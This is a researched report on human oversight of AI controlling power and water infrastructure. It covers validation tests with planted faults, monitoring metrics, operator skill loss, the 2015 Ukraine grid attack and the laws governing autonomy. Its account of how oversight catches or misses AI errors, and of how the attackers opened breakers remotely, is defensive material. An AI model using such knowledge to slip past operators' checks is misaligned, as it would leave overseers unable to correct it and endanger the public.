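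The best model for such a test is integrated system validation, a method from nuclear power described in the NRC's NUREG-0711. It was designed for conventional automation, not AI. Crews work through realistic events on a simulator, and testers judge the equipment, software, procedures and people as one system.

### Running the AI on live data without control

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to test AI first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic systems that include physical controllers but do not run the plant. Shadow running is a useful next stage, in which the AI receives live data and records what it would do while operators keep running the plant.

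Suppose the utility runs its breaker-closing AI this way for six months. The AI makes 400 proposals, and the operators do the same thing in 370 cases. The 30 disagreements are the most informative, and an engineer should judge each one without knowing which choice was the AI's. If the AI was wrong in 18 of them, its error rate is at least 4.5%, and higher if it and the operators sometimes made the same mistake. Operators should not see the proposals during this stage, because they might start copying them.

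Shadow running cannot test how the AI deals with the results of its own decisions. If the AI's chlorine settings were always slightly too low, the operators' correct doses would hide the problem, and the AI would start its next decision with well-treated water. The six months in which Yokkaichi's operators typed in the AI's settings were a stronger test of this, since the plant responded to the AI's choices. Shadow running also does not test how well operators would supervise the AI.

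### Planting faults in a simulator

To test supervision, the utility has to give operators something to catch. The table shows five events it could plant in a simulator.

| Planted event | Right response | What the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| At 3 am, the chlorine analyser starts to read too high and the AI lowers the dose | Restore the last normal dose | Minutes from the start of the fault to a safe dose |
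| The AI proposes closing a breaker, but the crew list on the screen is out of date | Call the crew and refuse | Share of dangerous proposals refused |
| The alarm program stops without warning, then a line trips | Notice the silence and check the screens by hand | Minutes until the whole shift knows |
| The AI proposes an unusual but correct switching plan | Approve it | Share of good plans refused |
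| In a storm, the AI fails, a telephone link goes down and two lines trip | Switch by hand in the agreed order | Time margin left, and any tasks the crew dropped |

The unusual but correct plan is there to measure wrong interventions. Without such trials, an operator could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

NUREG-0711 has detailed rules to stop a test from being too easy. The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design, although they can work for the same company. The participants should be ordinary operators, not engineers, trainers or crews known for good performance. The tests should cover the smallest permitted crew as well as a normal one and, as far as possible, night work. They should also include a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period, which is what a supervisor faces when an AI fails.

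The guide warns against choosing mostly textbook accidents. One of its examples is a burst tube in a steam generator, where radiation on the wrong side of the tube normally reveals the fault. If the radiation monitors have also failed, the remaining signs could have other causes, and the crew has to work out the cause from its knowledge of the plant. Several faults at once are harder to diagnose than the same faults one at a time because one can hide the evidence of another.

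Testers set the pass marks beforehand and state the basis for each, such as an engineering calculation or the performance of an existing control room. Participants train until their results are stable, but not on the test events. If the system misses a pass mark, the owner has to fix the problem before the NRC's reviewers will accept the design. Testers also allow a margin of error, since performance may vary more in real operation than in the tests.

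Even a careful simulator test probably overstates how well operators will perform in practice. They know that someone is watching and may try harder. NUREG-0711 refers readers to O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), *Integrated System Validation*, on this bias. A simulator also lacks the everyday conflict between safety and output, so an operator who would readily cut off a simulated district may hesitate to cut off real customers.

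### What a clean result proves

Suppose the crews catch every planted fault. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule is slightly pessimistic for small tests, so the table gives exact figures.

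| Trials without a miss | True miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Under 26% |
| 60 | Under 5% |
| 300 | Under 1% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% |

Testing six crews on ten planted faults each would provide 60 trials, which is a substantial exercise for a utility. Even if the crews caught every fault, their true miss rate could still be almost one in 20. To support a claim that the rate is under 1%, the utility would need 300 trials without a miss. When a mistake could electrocute someone, adding a lock that the repair crew controls is more practical than trying to prove that operators almost never make that mistake.

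Requiring a perfect score can also mean rejecting a good arrangement. Crews with a true miss rate of 1% have a 45% chance of missing at least one fault in 60. A test of 93 trials that allows one miss supports the same "under 5%" claim, and these crews would fail it only about 24% of the time. The utility has to choose the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it adds trials after a miss until the result looks acceptable.

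The trials also have to be independent and varied. A crew that has misunderstood a display may miss the same fault ten times, and testing crews on 60 analyser faults reveals little about how they handle a frozen screen.

The same arithmetic applies to time. If all 60 takeovers finish within 30 minutes, the utility can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of takeovers would take longer. An average takeover time of 15 minutes would not support that claim, because many fast takeovers can offset a few very slow ones.

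### What to track in service

The NRC does not expect plants to keep repeating the full validation. It wants them to monitor whether staff still perform as well as they did in the tests, with the closest attention to the actions that matter most for safety. For an AI, four measures would cover most of this:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: how often people refuse or reverse the AI's actions | A sudden rise may mean that the AI has met new conditions | A fall may mean a better AI or less careful operators |
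| Time spent per approval | Approvals too quick for any real check | An open request may only mean that the operator is busy with something else |
| Detection of planted faults | Whether people still catch mistakes | Operators may learn to recognise the fakes, or stay alert because there are so many |
| Age of limits: time since someone last reviewed each one | Limits that nobody maintains | Someone can renew the date without checking anything |

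Time per approval is most useful when the utility knows how long a proper check takes. If calling the repair crew takes two minutes and an operator approves closing a breaker after 20 seconds, the operator almost certainly did not call. Where the utility tracks the age of its limits, reviewers should record which data they examined.

Planted faults help explain changes in the override rate. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% in a year while operators still catch planted faults as often as before, the AI has probably improved. If their detection rate has fallen too, they may have stopped checking.

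The utility should suspend planted faults in live work during real emergencies. Planted faults accumulate slowly. One a week gives 52 a year, so a year without a miss supports a miss rate of under about 6% for the staff as a whole. An operator who received only five of them could catch them all and still have a true miss rate as high as 45%. Ranking individual operators on such numbers would be unfair and statistically meaningless.

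### Rules for more autonomy and less

The utility should write down in advance what would justify giving a function more autonomy, because after a quiet year there will be pressure to relax. To move chlorine dosing from live supervision to a weekly review of its limits, it might require all of the following:

- On 300 consecutive days, including a flood and a heatwave, no operator had to correct the AI.
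- The separate device that blocks dangerous doses has passed its tests.
- Staff have run the dosing by hand within the past six months.
- An engineer who neither bought nor built the AI has approved the change.

By the 3/n rule, 300 good days show only that the AI needs correcting on fewer than 1% of days, which could still be three or four days a year. The list therefore also requires the blocking device. The record is evidence of the AI's reliability only if operators were checking properly, so they must also detect a high share of planted faults over the same period.

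Moving back should be easier, so any one of these events could be enough:

- The blocking device has to stop a dose that the AI ordered.
- Someone updates the AI or replaces a sensor it uses.
- The shift has too few trained people to take over.

Each rule also has to name the mode the function moves to. If operators are missing planted faults, it would be better to narrow the AI's limits or hand the dosing to a simple controller until the utility has found the cause. Asking the same operators to approve every dose would make safety depend even more on their attention.

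Bosch and colleagues treat human oversight and the workforce's ability to keep its skills as separate dimensions of trustworthy autonomy. An organisation can do well on oversight but badly on skills. It may have a careful reviewer for every approval while fewer people each year could run the plant without the AI.

### How much skill people lose

Operators' ability to take over can decline even if the AI never changes. CISA's guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need during a failure, but it gives no figures. Nordic grid operators also raised skill requirements as a concern in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The most detailed measurements come from airline pilots, who use older automation, and from doctors who use AI.

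Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with the main automatic aids switched off.

The pilots did much worse on thinking tasks. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted height.

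The researchers also planted instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on a problem, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

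Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so the study does not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that skills fade when people stop following what the automation is doing. A water operator may similarly remember how to set a chlorine pump by hand but struggle to work out the right dose.

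The best-known evidence about AI comes from four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopies. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues and reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

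A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the introduction of AI, so the extra workload may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

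A newer Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
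| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. However, the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

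The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. That would be less reassuring for a control room than for a hospital, because an operator may have to take over minutes after the AI fails.

Very little research has measured skill loss among control-room staff. One of the closest studies, *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* by ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, tried out ways to measure it with five military air traffic controllers in a simulator. Five people are enough to test a method but not to estimate how fast controllers in general lose their skills. A utility that wants to know how fast its own operators lose skills will have to measure that itself.

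### What keeps skills alive

Simple refreshers can help operators keep their skills. An old NASA study of a simulated space launch found that performance on emergency procedures had fallen to an unacceptable level after one month without practice and was more than ten times worse after four. Going over checklists and attending briefings largely prevented the loss. According to a review of studies of high-risk industries by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), even watching a video can refresh a skill, although less experienced staff gain more from hands-on practice. In experiments, refreshers also helped volunteers remember how to start up a simulated process plant.

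Simulator training works too, but its effects fade. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, emergency doctors did well immediately after training in procedures they rarely perform on children. Performance was 15% lower after six months, and by four years it was no better than that of doctors without the training. The study compared separate groups of doctors, which may have differed in other ways.

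These jobs differ too much from control-room work for an exact timetable. A sensible start would be to run through the emergency checklists monthly and hold a simulator session every six months, with more frequent sessions if test results decline.

The content of the drills matters as much as their frequency. Seven of the pilots in Casner's study said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the planted faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If a water company drills the same analyser fault every spring, its operators may memorise the response instead of learning to diagnose faults. CISA's guidance recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. A drill can require this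 check by making the AI's display wrong in a different way each time.

Manual shifts, in which operators run a function without the AI for a few hours, are a reasonable precaution, but there is no good trial of them in control rooms. During these shifts, operators should make the decisions themselves as well as carry them out. Casner and colleagues found that even flying by hand gives pilots poor practice if they still follow a computer's steering directions. Similarly, an operator who sets a dose by hand but copies the AI's figure gets little practice at working it out. Manual shifts carry some risk, so a utility should hold them in calm conditions with the safety functions active.

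Telling operators to monitor the AI more actively is the remedy least certain to work. Casner and colleagues propose it, but they also question whether people can stay attentive to an automated system that seldom fails.

### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distributors in Ukraine, and the companies had to use their fallback without warning. Their control systems were ordinary software, not AI, but the operators faced the same problem a failed AI would cause, because they could no longer trust or use the system that ran the network.

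The US Department of Homeland Security sent a team to interview the companies' staff and described the attack in a public alert two months later. The attackers had obtained working passwords in advance. They struck the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, using the companies' own remote-control software to open breakers. They then wiped some of the computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers from the control room. They had also scheduled the backup power supplies of some servers to switch off.

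According to Wired, an operator at one company watched the cursor move across his screen by itself and open breakers. He tried to regain control, but the attackers logged him out and changed his password, so an on-screen override would have been useless too.

Staff switched to manual operation and drove to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within one to six hours. The control centres took much longer to recover, and more than two months later staff still had to operate some equipment manually.

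The fallback worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had people who could reach them and knew how to use them. The task was also fairly simple because the attackers had opened the breakers but left the lines and transformers largely undamaged. Closing the breakers in a safe order restored supply. Wired reported that experts were concerned that many American grid control systems have no manual backup, which would make a similar attack harder to recover from.

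### Could a utility with fewer staff do the same?

A utility that has cut its field crews after automating may still have manual switches but too few people to use them. The effect is easy to estimate:

Restoration time = number of substations / number of crews × time per visit

Suppose a faulty update opens breakers at 30 of the invented utility's substations, and each visit takes 40 minutes, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in two hours. If the utility had cut its crews to three, the work would take six hours and 40 minutes, longer than the longest outage in Ukraine. If only one member of each crew still knew the switching procedure, a few absences could add several more hours.

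Functions that need constant adjustment are harder to cover. Suppose the AI controls chlorine at 12 treatment works, and manual control takes five minutes of work per site every 15 minutes. If staff can do this remotely, the utility needs 12 × 5 / 15, or four people, at any moment. If the remote link has failed too, the utility needs someone at every site. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so the four remote posts alone would need about 20 trained people.

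Borrowing staff from neighbouring companies helps only if the neighbours don't need them at the same time. The attackers in Ukraine hit three companies almost at once, and a faulty update from a shared AI supplier could also affect several companies at once.

A company with a small staff could therefore do what the Ukrainians did only if it had planned for it. It could keep enough crews for manual switching, or install a simple controller that keeps the water safe without the AI or a remote link. The controller often makes more sense for chlorine, because few companies will pay 20 people to stand by in case of a failure. Either way, the company should include the cost of the fallback when it estimates the savings from automation.

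A utility can test whether its operators are still able to take over by switching the AI off for a day in mild weather and running the system with only the people who would normally be on shift. It should bar the crews from using the AI's screens and, for part of the day, the remote links. If the exercise succeeds only because a retired engineer came in to help, the utility no longer has a working fallback.

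## What laws and official guidance require

So far, most of these tests and fallbacks are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they will not apply to infrastructure until December 2027. Two California bills that would have required human approval both stalled. Montana requires only a written policy, and the main international guidance on AI in operational technology is not binding.

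### Which infrastructure AI the European Union treats as high-risk

The AI Act applies its oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The infrastructure entry, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This is narrower than the eleven sectors EU law counts as critical. Medical devices and aircraft, for example, come under separate product laws.

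Most of the argument is about what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

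The second test can cover AI that nobody sells as safety equipment. The invented utility's breaker-closing AI is meant to restore power, but on a plain reading it is a safety component, because closing a breaker at the wrong moment can electrocute a repair worker.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, set a narrower test. Infrastructure AI counts as high-risk only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop, and a member state has formally identified the company using it as a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Two waterworks could run the same chlorine AI under different rules if only one has been identified this way.

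Under the draft, an assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The utility's separate device for blocking dangerous chlorine doses might therefore take the AI out of the high-risk class. This makes some sense, because the device makes the AI less dangerous. But the Act would then not require the utility to assign anyone to watch for faults the device misses.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, shows how hard the line is to draw:

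| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, with separate safety systems | No |

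The first two rows are almost the same system. The Commission excludes the third because the operator decides what to do and a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which could mislead operators as the alarm system did in Ohio in 2003 when it went silent.

These examples are also hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. The European Commission writes there that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, and that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a human. A supplier can claim an exemption for limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, but has to justify it. Splitting the AI into modules doesn't avoid the classification either. If one AI agent plans a switching sequence and another closes the breakers, the two count as a single system.

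The guidelines are not binding and may change. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), consultation closed on 23 July and the final version is due by the end of 2026. Until then, a utility whose AI could injure someone by failing would be wise to treat that AI as high-risk. The utility can write the Act's requirements into its purchase contract and, according to the draft, can do so without revealing whether it is on the list of critical entities.

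### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column applies them to the chlorine AI.

| Ability | Chlorine example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The operator knows which analyser the AI relies on and can compare it with another |
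| Remain aware of automation bias | The operator knows that a normal reading may hide a wrong dose |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows how far the AI has moved the dose from its usual level |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator can restore the last normal dose |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The pump holds a safe dose when the AI stops |

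These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. The Act is stricter about one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act doesn't require such confirmation for opening a breaker or changing a chlorine dose.

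In-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight fit Article 14 easily. Above-the-loop oversight can fit too, if the people who set the limits can see what the system is doing and stop it. Even the utility's battery, which has to respond within three seconds, could probably comply. Staff could not veto individual releases of power, but they could monitor the battery's behaviour over the day and switch it to the simple backup rule.

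The Act does not forbid fully automated operation, and the Commission's draft confirms that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use. However, it is hard to see how a high-risk system could comply if nobody could monitor it or stop it safely. The Act therefore allows a function to run without a person but makes it difficult to remove people from oversight altogether.

The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places too much of the responsibility on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty about awareness. More fundamentally, Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. An inspector would learn more from the share of planted faults that operators catch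 than from their course certificates.

### What the operator has to show, and from when

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. For a high-risk system, Article 26 requires a deployer to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are suitable;
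- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- suspend the system, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk.

An inspector could therefore ask a water company who was overseeing the chlorine AI on a given night, what training they had, and whether they could stop it without asking a manager. The duty to suspend also makes a fallback necessary in practice, because a company can't suspend its chlorine AI if it has no other way to dose the water.

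Six months is a short time to keep logs for infrastructure. By August, a company could have deleted its records from a cold spell in January, when engineers are preparing for the next winter. A utility that wants to compare the same season across several years will need to keep its logs longer.

Deployers also have fewer duties in infrastructure than in some other fields. As a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing shows, the Act exempts listed infrastructure systems from its fundamental rights impact assessment, a check on how an AI might affect people before its first use. A utility could therefore skip this assessment before introducing an AI that chooses which districts lose power.

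The infrastructure duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

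If a supplier puts a model on the market before the December 2027 date, the new duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A private utility could therefore install a system in 2030 without meeting the oversight rules, provided that the supplier had sold the first unit in November 2027 and had not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

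A lot will depend on what counts as a significant change, especially for software that is updated every few weeks. The Commission plans more guidelines on compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A utility buying AI now should ask when the supplier first sold that model and which kinds of update would end the exemption.

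### Voluntary guidance for operational technology

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 is closer to the daily work of a control room. The agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, who are not required to follow it.

The guidance's clearest advice on oversight modes is to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. "Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", so it leaves some room for AI that acts without approval. If an AI only reads data and recommends maintenance, its recommendations can go through the company's existing process for approving changes.

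The advice is more specific for AI that changes control logic, the program that determines how equipment responds to its sensors. The agencies recommend intervention points, at which a person has to get involved. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state can trigger one. The chlorine AI, for example, might adjust the dose by itself but wait for an operator before changing the formula that links dose to water flow, or when two analysers gave conflicting readings.

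The agencies give no figures for the thresholds at which a system should return to non-AI control. Two companies could both follow the guidance yet hand control back at very different points, so each needs to work out its own time margin. Emergency plans should also include ways to bypass the AI.

A company that says it follows the guidance should be able to produce:

- a list of its AI components and of the equipment that depends on them;
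- logs of what went into and came out of each AI;
- the thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and test results showing that the return works;
- contract terms that let its operators disable AI features.

The logs should record the AI under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. After an attack like the one in Ukraine in 2015, investigators would need to know whether an operator, an intruder or the AI opened each breaker. The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", so a company can't pass that responsibility to the software.

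### California's two stalled bills

California came closer to making human approval the legal default. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) show that Senator McNerney's bill began as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. A later version instead required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve every plan or action beforehand. It exempted existing systems if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them.

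The last version had a broader exception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) explains that an agency could have replaced approval with periodic review if its oversight staff decided that approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation. Someone would still have had to monitor the system in real time.

Under this test, the exception would have depended on disruption to the AI, not danger to the public. Almost any approval step disrupts an AI that acts every few minutes, so the exception could have covered most continuous control. The people responsible for oversight would also have decided whether the exception applied. Each agency would have had to assess its AI every year, including the risk of mass casualties or more than $500,000 of property damage. It would have sent a summary to the state's Department of Technology, but the public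 would have had no right to see it.

SB 833 would have covered only state agencies that run, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. It would have applied to a state transport department using AI to manage traffic, but not to a private power company or a city-owned waterworks. The Senate passed it 37–0, but an Assembly committee declined to advance it on 13 August 2026. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

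McNerney's other bill, SB 1011, was aimed at electricity and gas utilities and, as introduced in February 2026, was much stricter. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), a person would have had to review and approve every output of a high-risk automated system, and that person would have had to be a licensed engineer if the output amounted to an engineering decision. The bill would also have banned high-risk systems that could carry out actions independently, leaving only in-the-loop operation.

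A utility would also have had to file a safety plan, log every automated action and be able to override the system. Before using a system in operations, the utility would have had to run it for 18 months, or a different period set by the regulator, with a person checking and approving every change. Eighteen months is three times as long as operators at Yokkaichi spent entering the AI's settings by hand.

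The committee's staff pointed out that the bill's definition covered far more than AI. It included valves that shut off gas after an earthquake and automatic reclosers, which cut power when they sense a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears. Requiring approval for these devices could have made utilities less safe, because the devices have to act before a person can. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill "a de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities.

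The staff suggested that California's utilities regulator write standards for AI instead. Utilities would disclose how they used AI, and the regulator could prohibit a model that made service less safe, reliable or affordable. Lawmakers amended the bill twice in April and May, and three committees approved it. But LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May at McNerney's own request, and the Senate took no further action.

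### Montana's law

A Montana bill originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". An amendment deleted this duty, the main oversight requirement, before the governor signed the bill into law in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

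Section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated (2025) requires an organisation whose critical AI system controls all or part of an infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The organisation must write the policy "after deploying the system", so the AI can start work before the policy exists. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

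The law permits all four modes of oversight, and the policy is the only thing an inspector could ask to see. The utility wouldn't have to show that an operator could stop the AI or that anyone had practised running the plant without it. A good policy would cover both, since the recognised frameworks deal with risk management in general, but a company could argue that a policy covering much less was reasonable.

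The rest of the law may also make stricter rules harder to introduce. It gives people a right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, and requires any government restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Protecting drinking water would surely count as compelling, but a rule requiring approval for every automated action might still fail for being too broad.

### Nuclear reactors in the United States

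The NRC has its own scale of AI autonomy. Its strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, has four levels above using no AI at all:

1. Insight: the machine assists a person's decision.
2. Collaboration: the machine augments a person's decision.
3. Operation: the machine decides and a person supervises.
4. Fully autonomous: the machine decides with no human intervention.

At the first two levels, a person makes the decision. The third level corresponds to on-the-loop oversight and the fourth to out-of-the-loop operation. The scale helps the NRC plan its reviews but does not authorise anything. The agency expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

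The long-standing licence conditions for US power reactors are stricter and require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, although automatic trips can still shut it down without the operator. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so anyone planning a reactor with no operator will need to check the latest rules.

### Legal force and permitted modes

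| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Permitted modes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk infrastructure AI | Law; oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 | All four, if people can monitor the system and stop it safely |
| European Commission's classification guidelines | Draft; not binding | No mode excluded; they help decide which systems are high-risk |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary | All four, but with limits on active control without a person in the loop |
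| California SB 833 | Not law; held in committee | In the loop; on the loop with periodic review where approval would be "substantially disruptive" |
| California SB 1011, as introduced | Not law; on the inactive file when the session ended | In the loop only, for high-risk systems |
| Montana section 2-10-205 | Law | All four |
| NRC's levels of AI autonomy | Planning tool; not binding | None authorised or excluded |
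| NRC's licence conditions for power reactors | Binding; under revision since 2025 | No unattended reactor; individual safety functions can run out of the loop |

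## Should fully autonomous operation be prohibited?

The EU and Montana both let AI run a function without a person, and California's attempts to require human approval failed. Whether lawmakers should prohibit fully autonomous operation depends on what the ban would cover. A ban on every function that runs without a person would outlaw protective relays, which are not AI and do a job no person could do.

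A narrower ban might read:

*Nobody may let an AI system send commands to critical infrastructure equipment, where a wrong or missing command could kill someone or cut off an essential service to more than 10,000 people, unless...*

Here, an AI system means a controller that learned its behaviour from data, which excludes a relay whose setting an engineer chose. The ban covers the AI systems that control the hypothetical utility's battery, chlorine and breaker closing. It does not cover the utility's pump-repair planner, because the planner sends no commands to equipment.

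How strict the ban is depends on the words after "unless". The table compares three versions.

| Version | The AI may act only if | Modes it leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person has approved the action | In the loop | It rules out AI wherever people are too slow |
| Supervisor | A person is watching and able to take over in time | In or on the loop | A person can be present but unable to help |
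| Safeguard | An independent safety function can make the equipment safe, and staff have tested a fallback | All four | It covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw |

Each condition needs a definition that an inspector can check. "In time" should mean a positive time margin, measured with ordinary crews. A safety function is independent if it shares no sensor, software or command link with the AI. A fallback counts as tested if the people normally on shift have used it within, say, the past six months.

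Strictly speaking, the safeguard version restricts full autonomy rather than banning it. It would allow the utility's battery to keep running, even though a failure could contribute to a regional blackout and nobody could take over within three seconds. But all three versions would prohibit a city from leaving an AI in charge of its water treatment with no operators on duty and no other way to treat the water.

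### The case for prohibition

**Crises fall outside what the AI has learned.** AI learns to handle the kinds of variation in its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that a crisis can come from a risk that people know about but don't understand, one they have seen but not recognised as a risk, or one that nobody has imagined. They do not expect better technology to remove such surprises, because the uncertainty comes from how hazards and infrastructure affect each other. If a flood filled a waterworks' intake with sand on the same night that a cyberattack stopped its chlorine deliveries, the AI might repeat whatever worked in the last flood.

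People would not have seen such a night before either, and stress would make their decisions worse. But they could borrow chlorine from a neighbouring works or tell residents to boil their water, even if nobody had listed those actions in advance.

The best reply to this argument is that it concerns only a few unusual nights, while a ban would apply every night. A trigger that hands control to people in unusual conditions would preserve more of the AI's benefit than a ban. Sharma and Pursiainen do not propose a general ban. They write that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough, and they leave millisecond balancing to machines. However, nobody can write a trigger for a surprise they haven't imagined, so the argument still justifies keeping people who can run the works without the AI.

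**Failures spread between linked systems.** Most other infrastructure depends on electricity and telecommunications, so an AI failure in either can cause damage far from where it began. CISA warns in its guidance that AI can also increase the risk of cascading failures by linking actions more tightly. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is becoming essential to power and communications networks but also needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. A blackout could therefore disable the data centre hosting the AI that is supposed to help restore power.

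The risk is greater if many utilities rely on one model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats this as a distinct kind of systemic risk. Suppose 20 utilities each use an AI that fails badly once every ten years. If the failures are unrelated, about two utilities have one in a typical year, and the others can lend them crews. If all 20 share one model with the same failure rate, they all fail together about once a decade. Buying from different suppliers may not solve this, because separately developed models can share weaknesses (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

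A shared model may still be the better choice if it is more reliable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), on decisions such as hiring and lending, finds that using several algorithms has an informational advantage if the shared one is no better than each alternative. If the shared model failed only once every 50 years, the 20 utilities would average 0.4 failures a year instead of two. Having fewer but simultaneous failures might be a good trade in hiring, but it is less attractive for a power grid, where 20 simultaneous failures can do far more than 20 times the damage of one.

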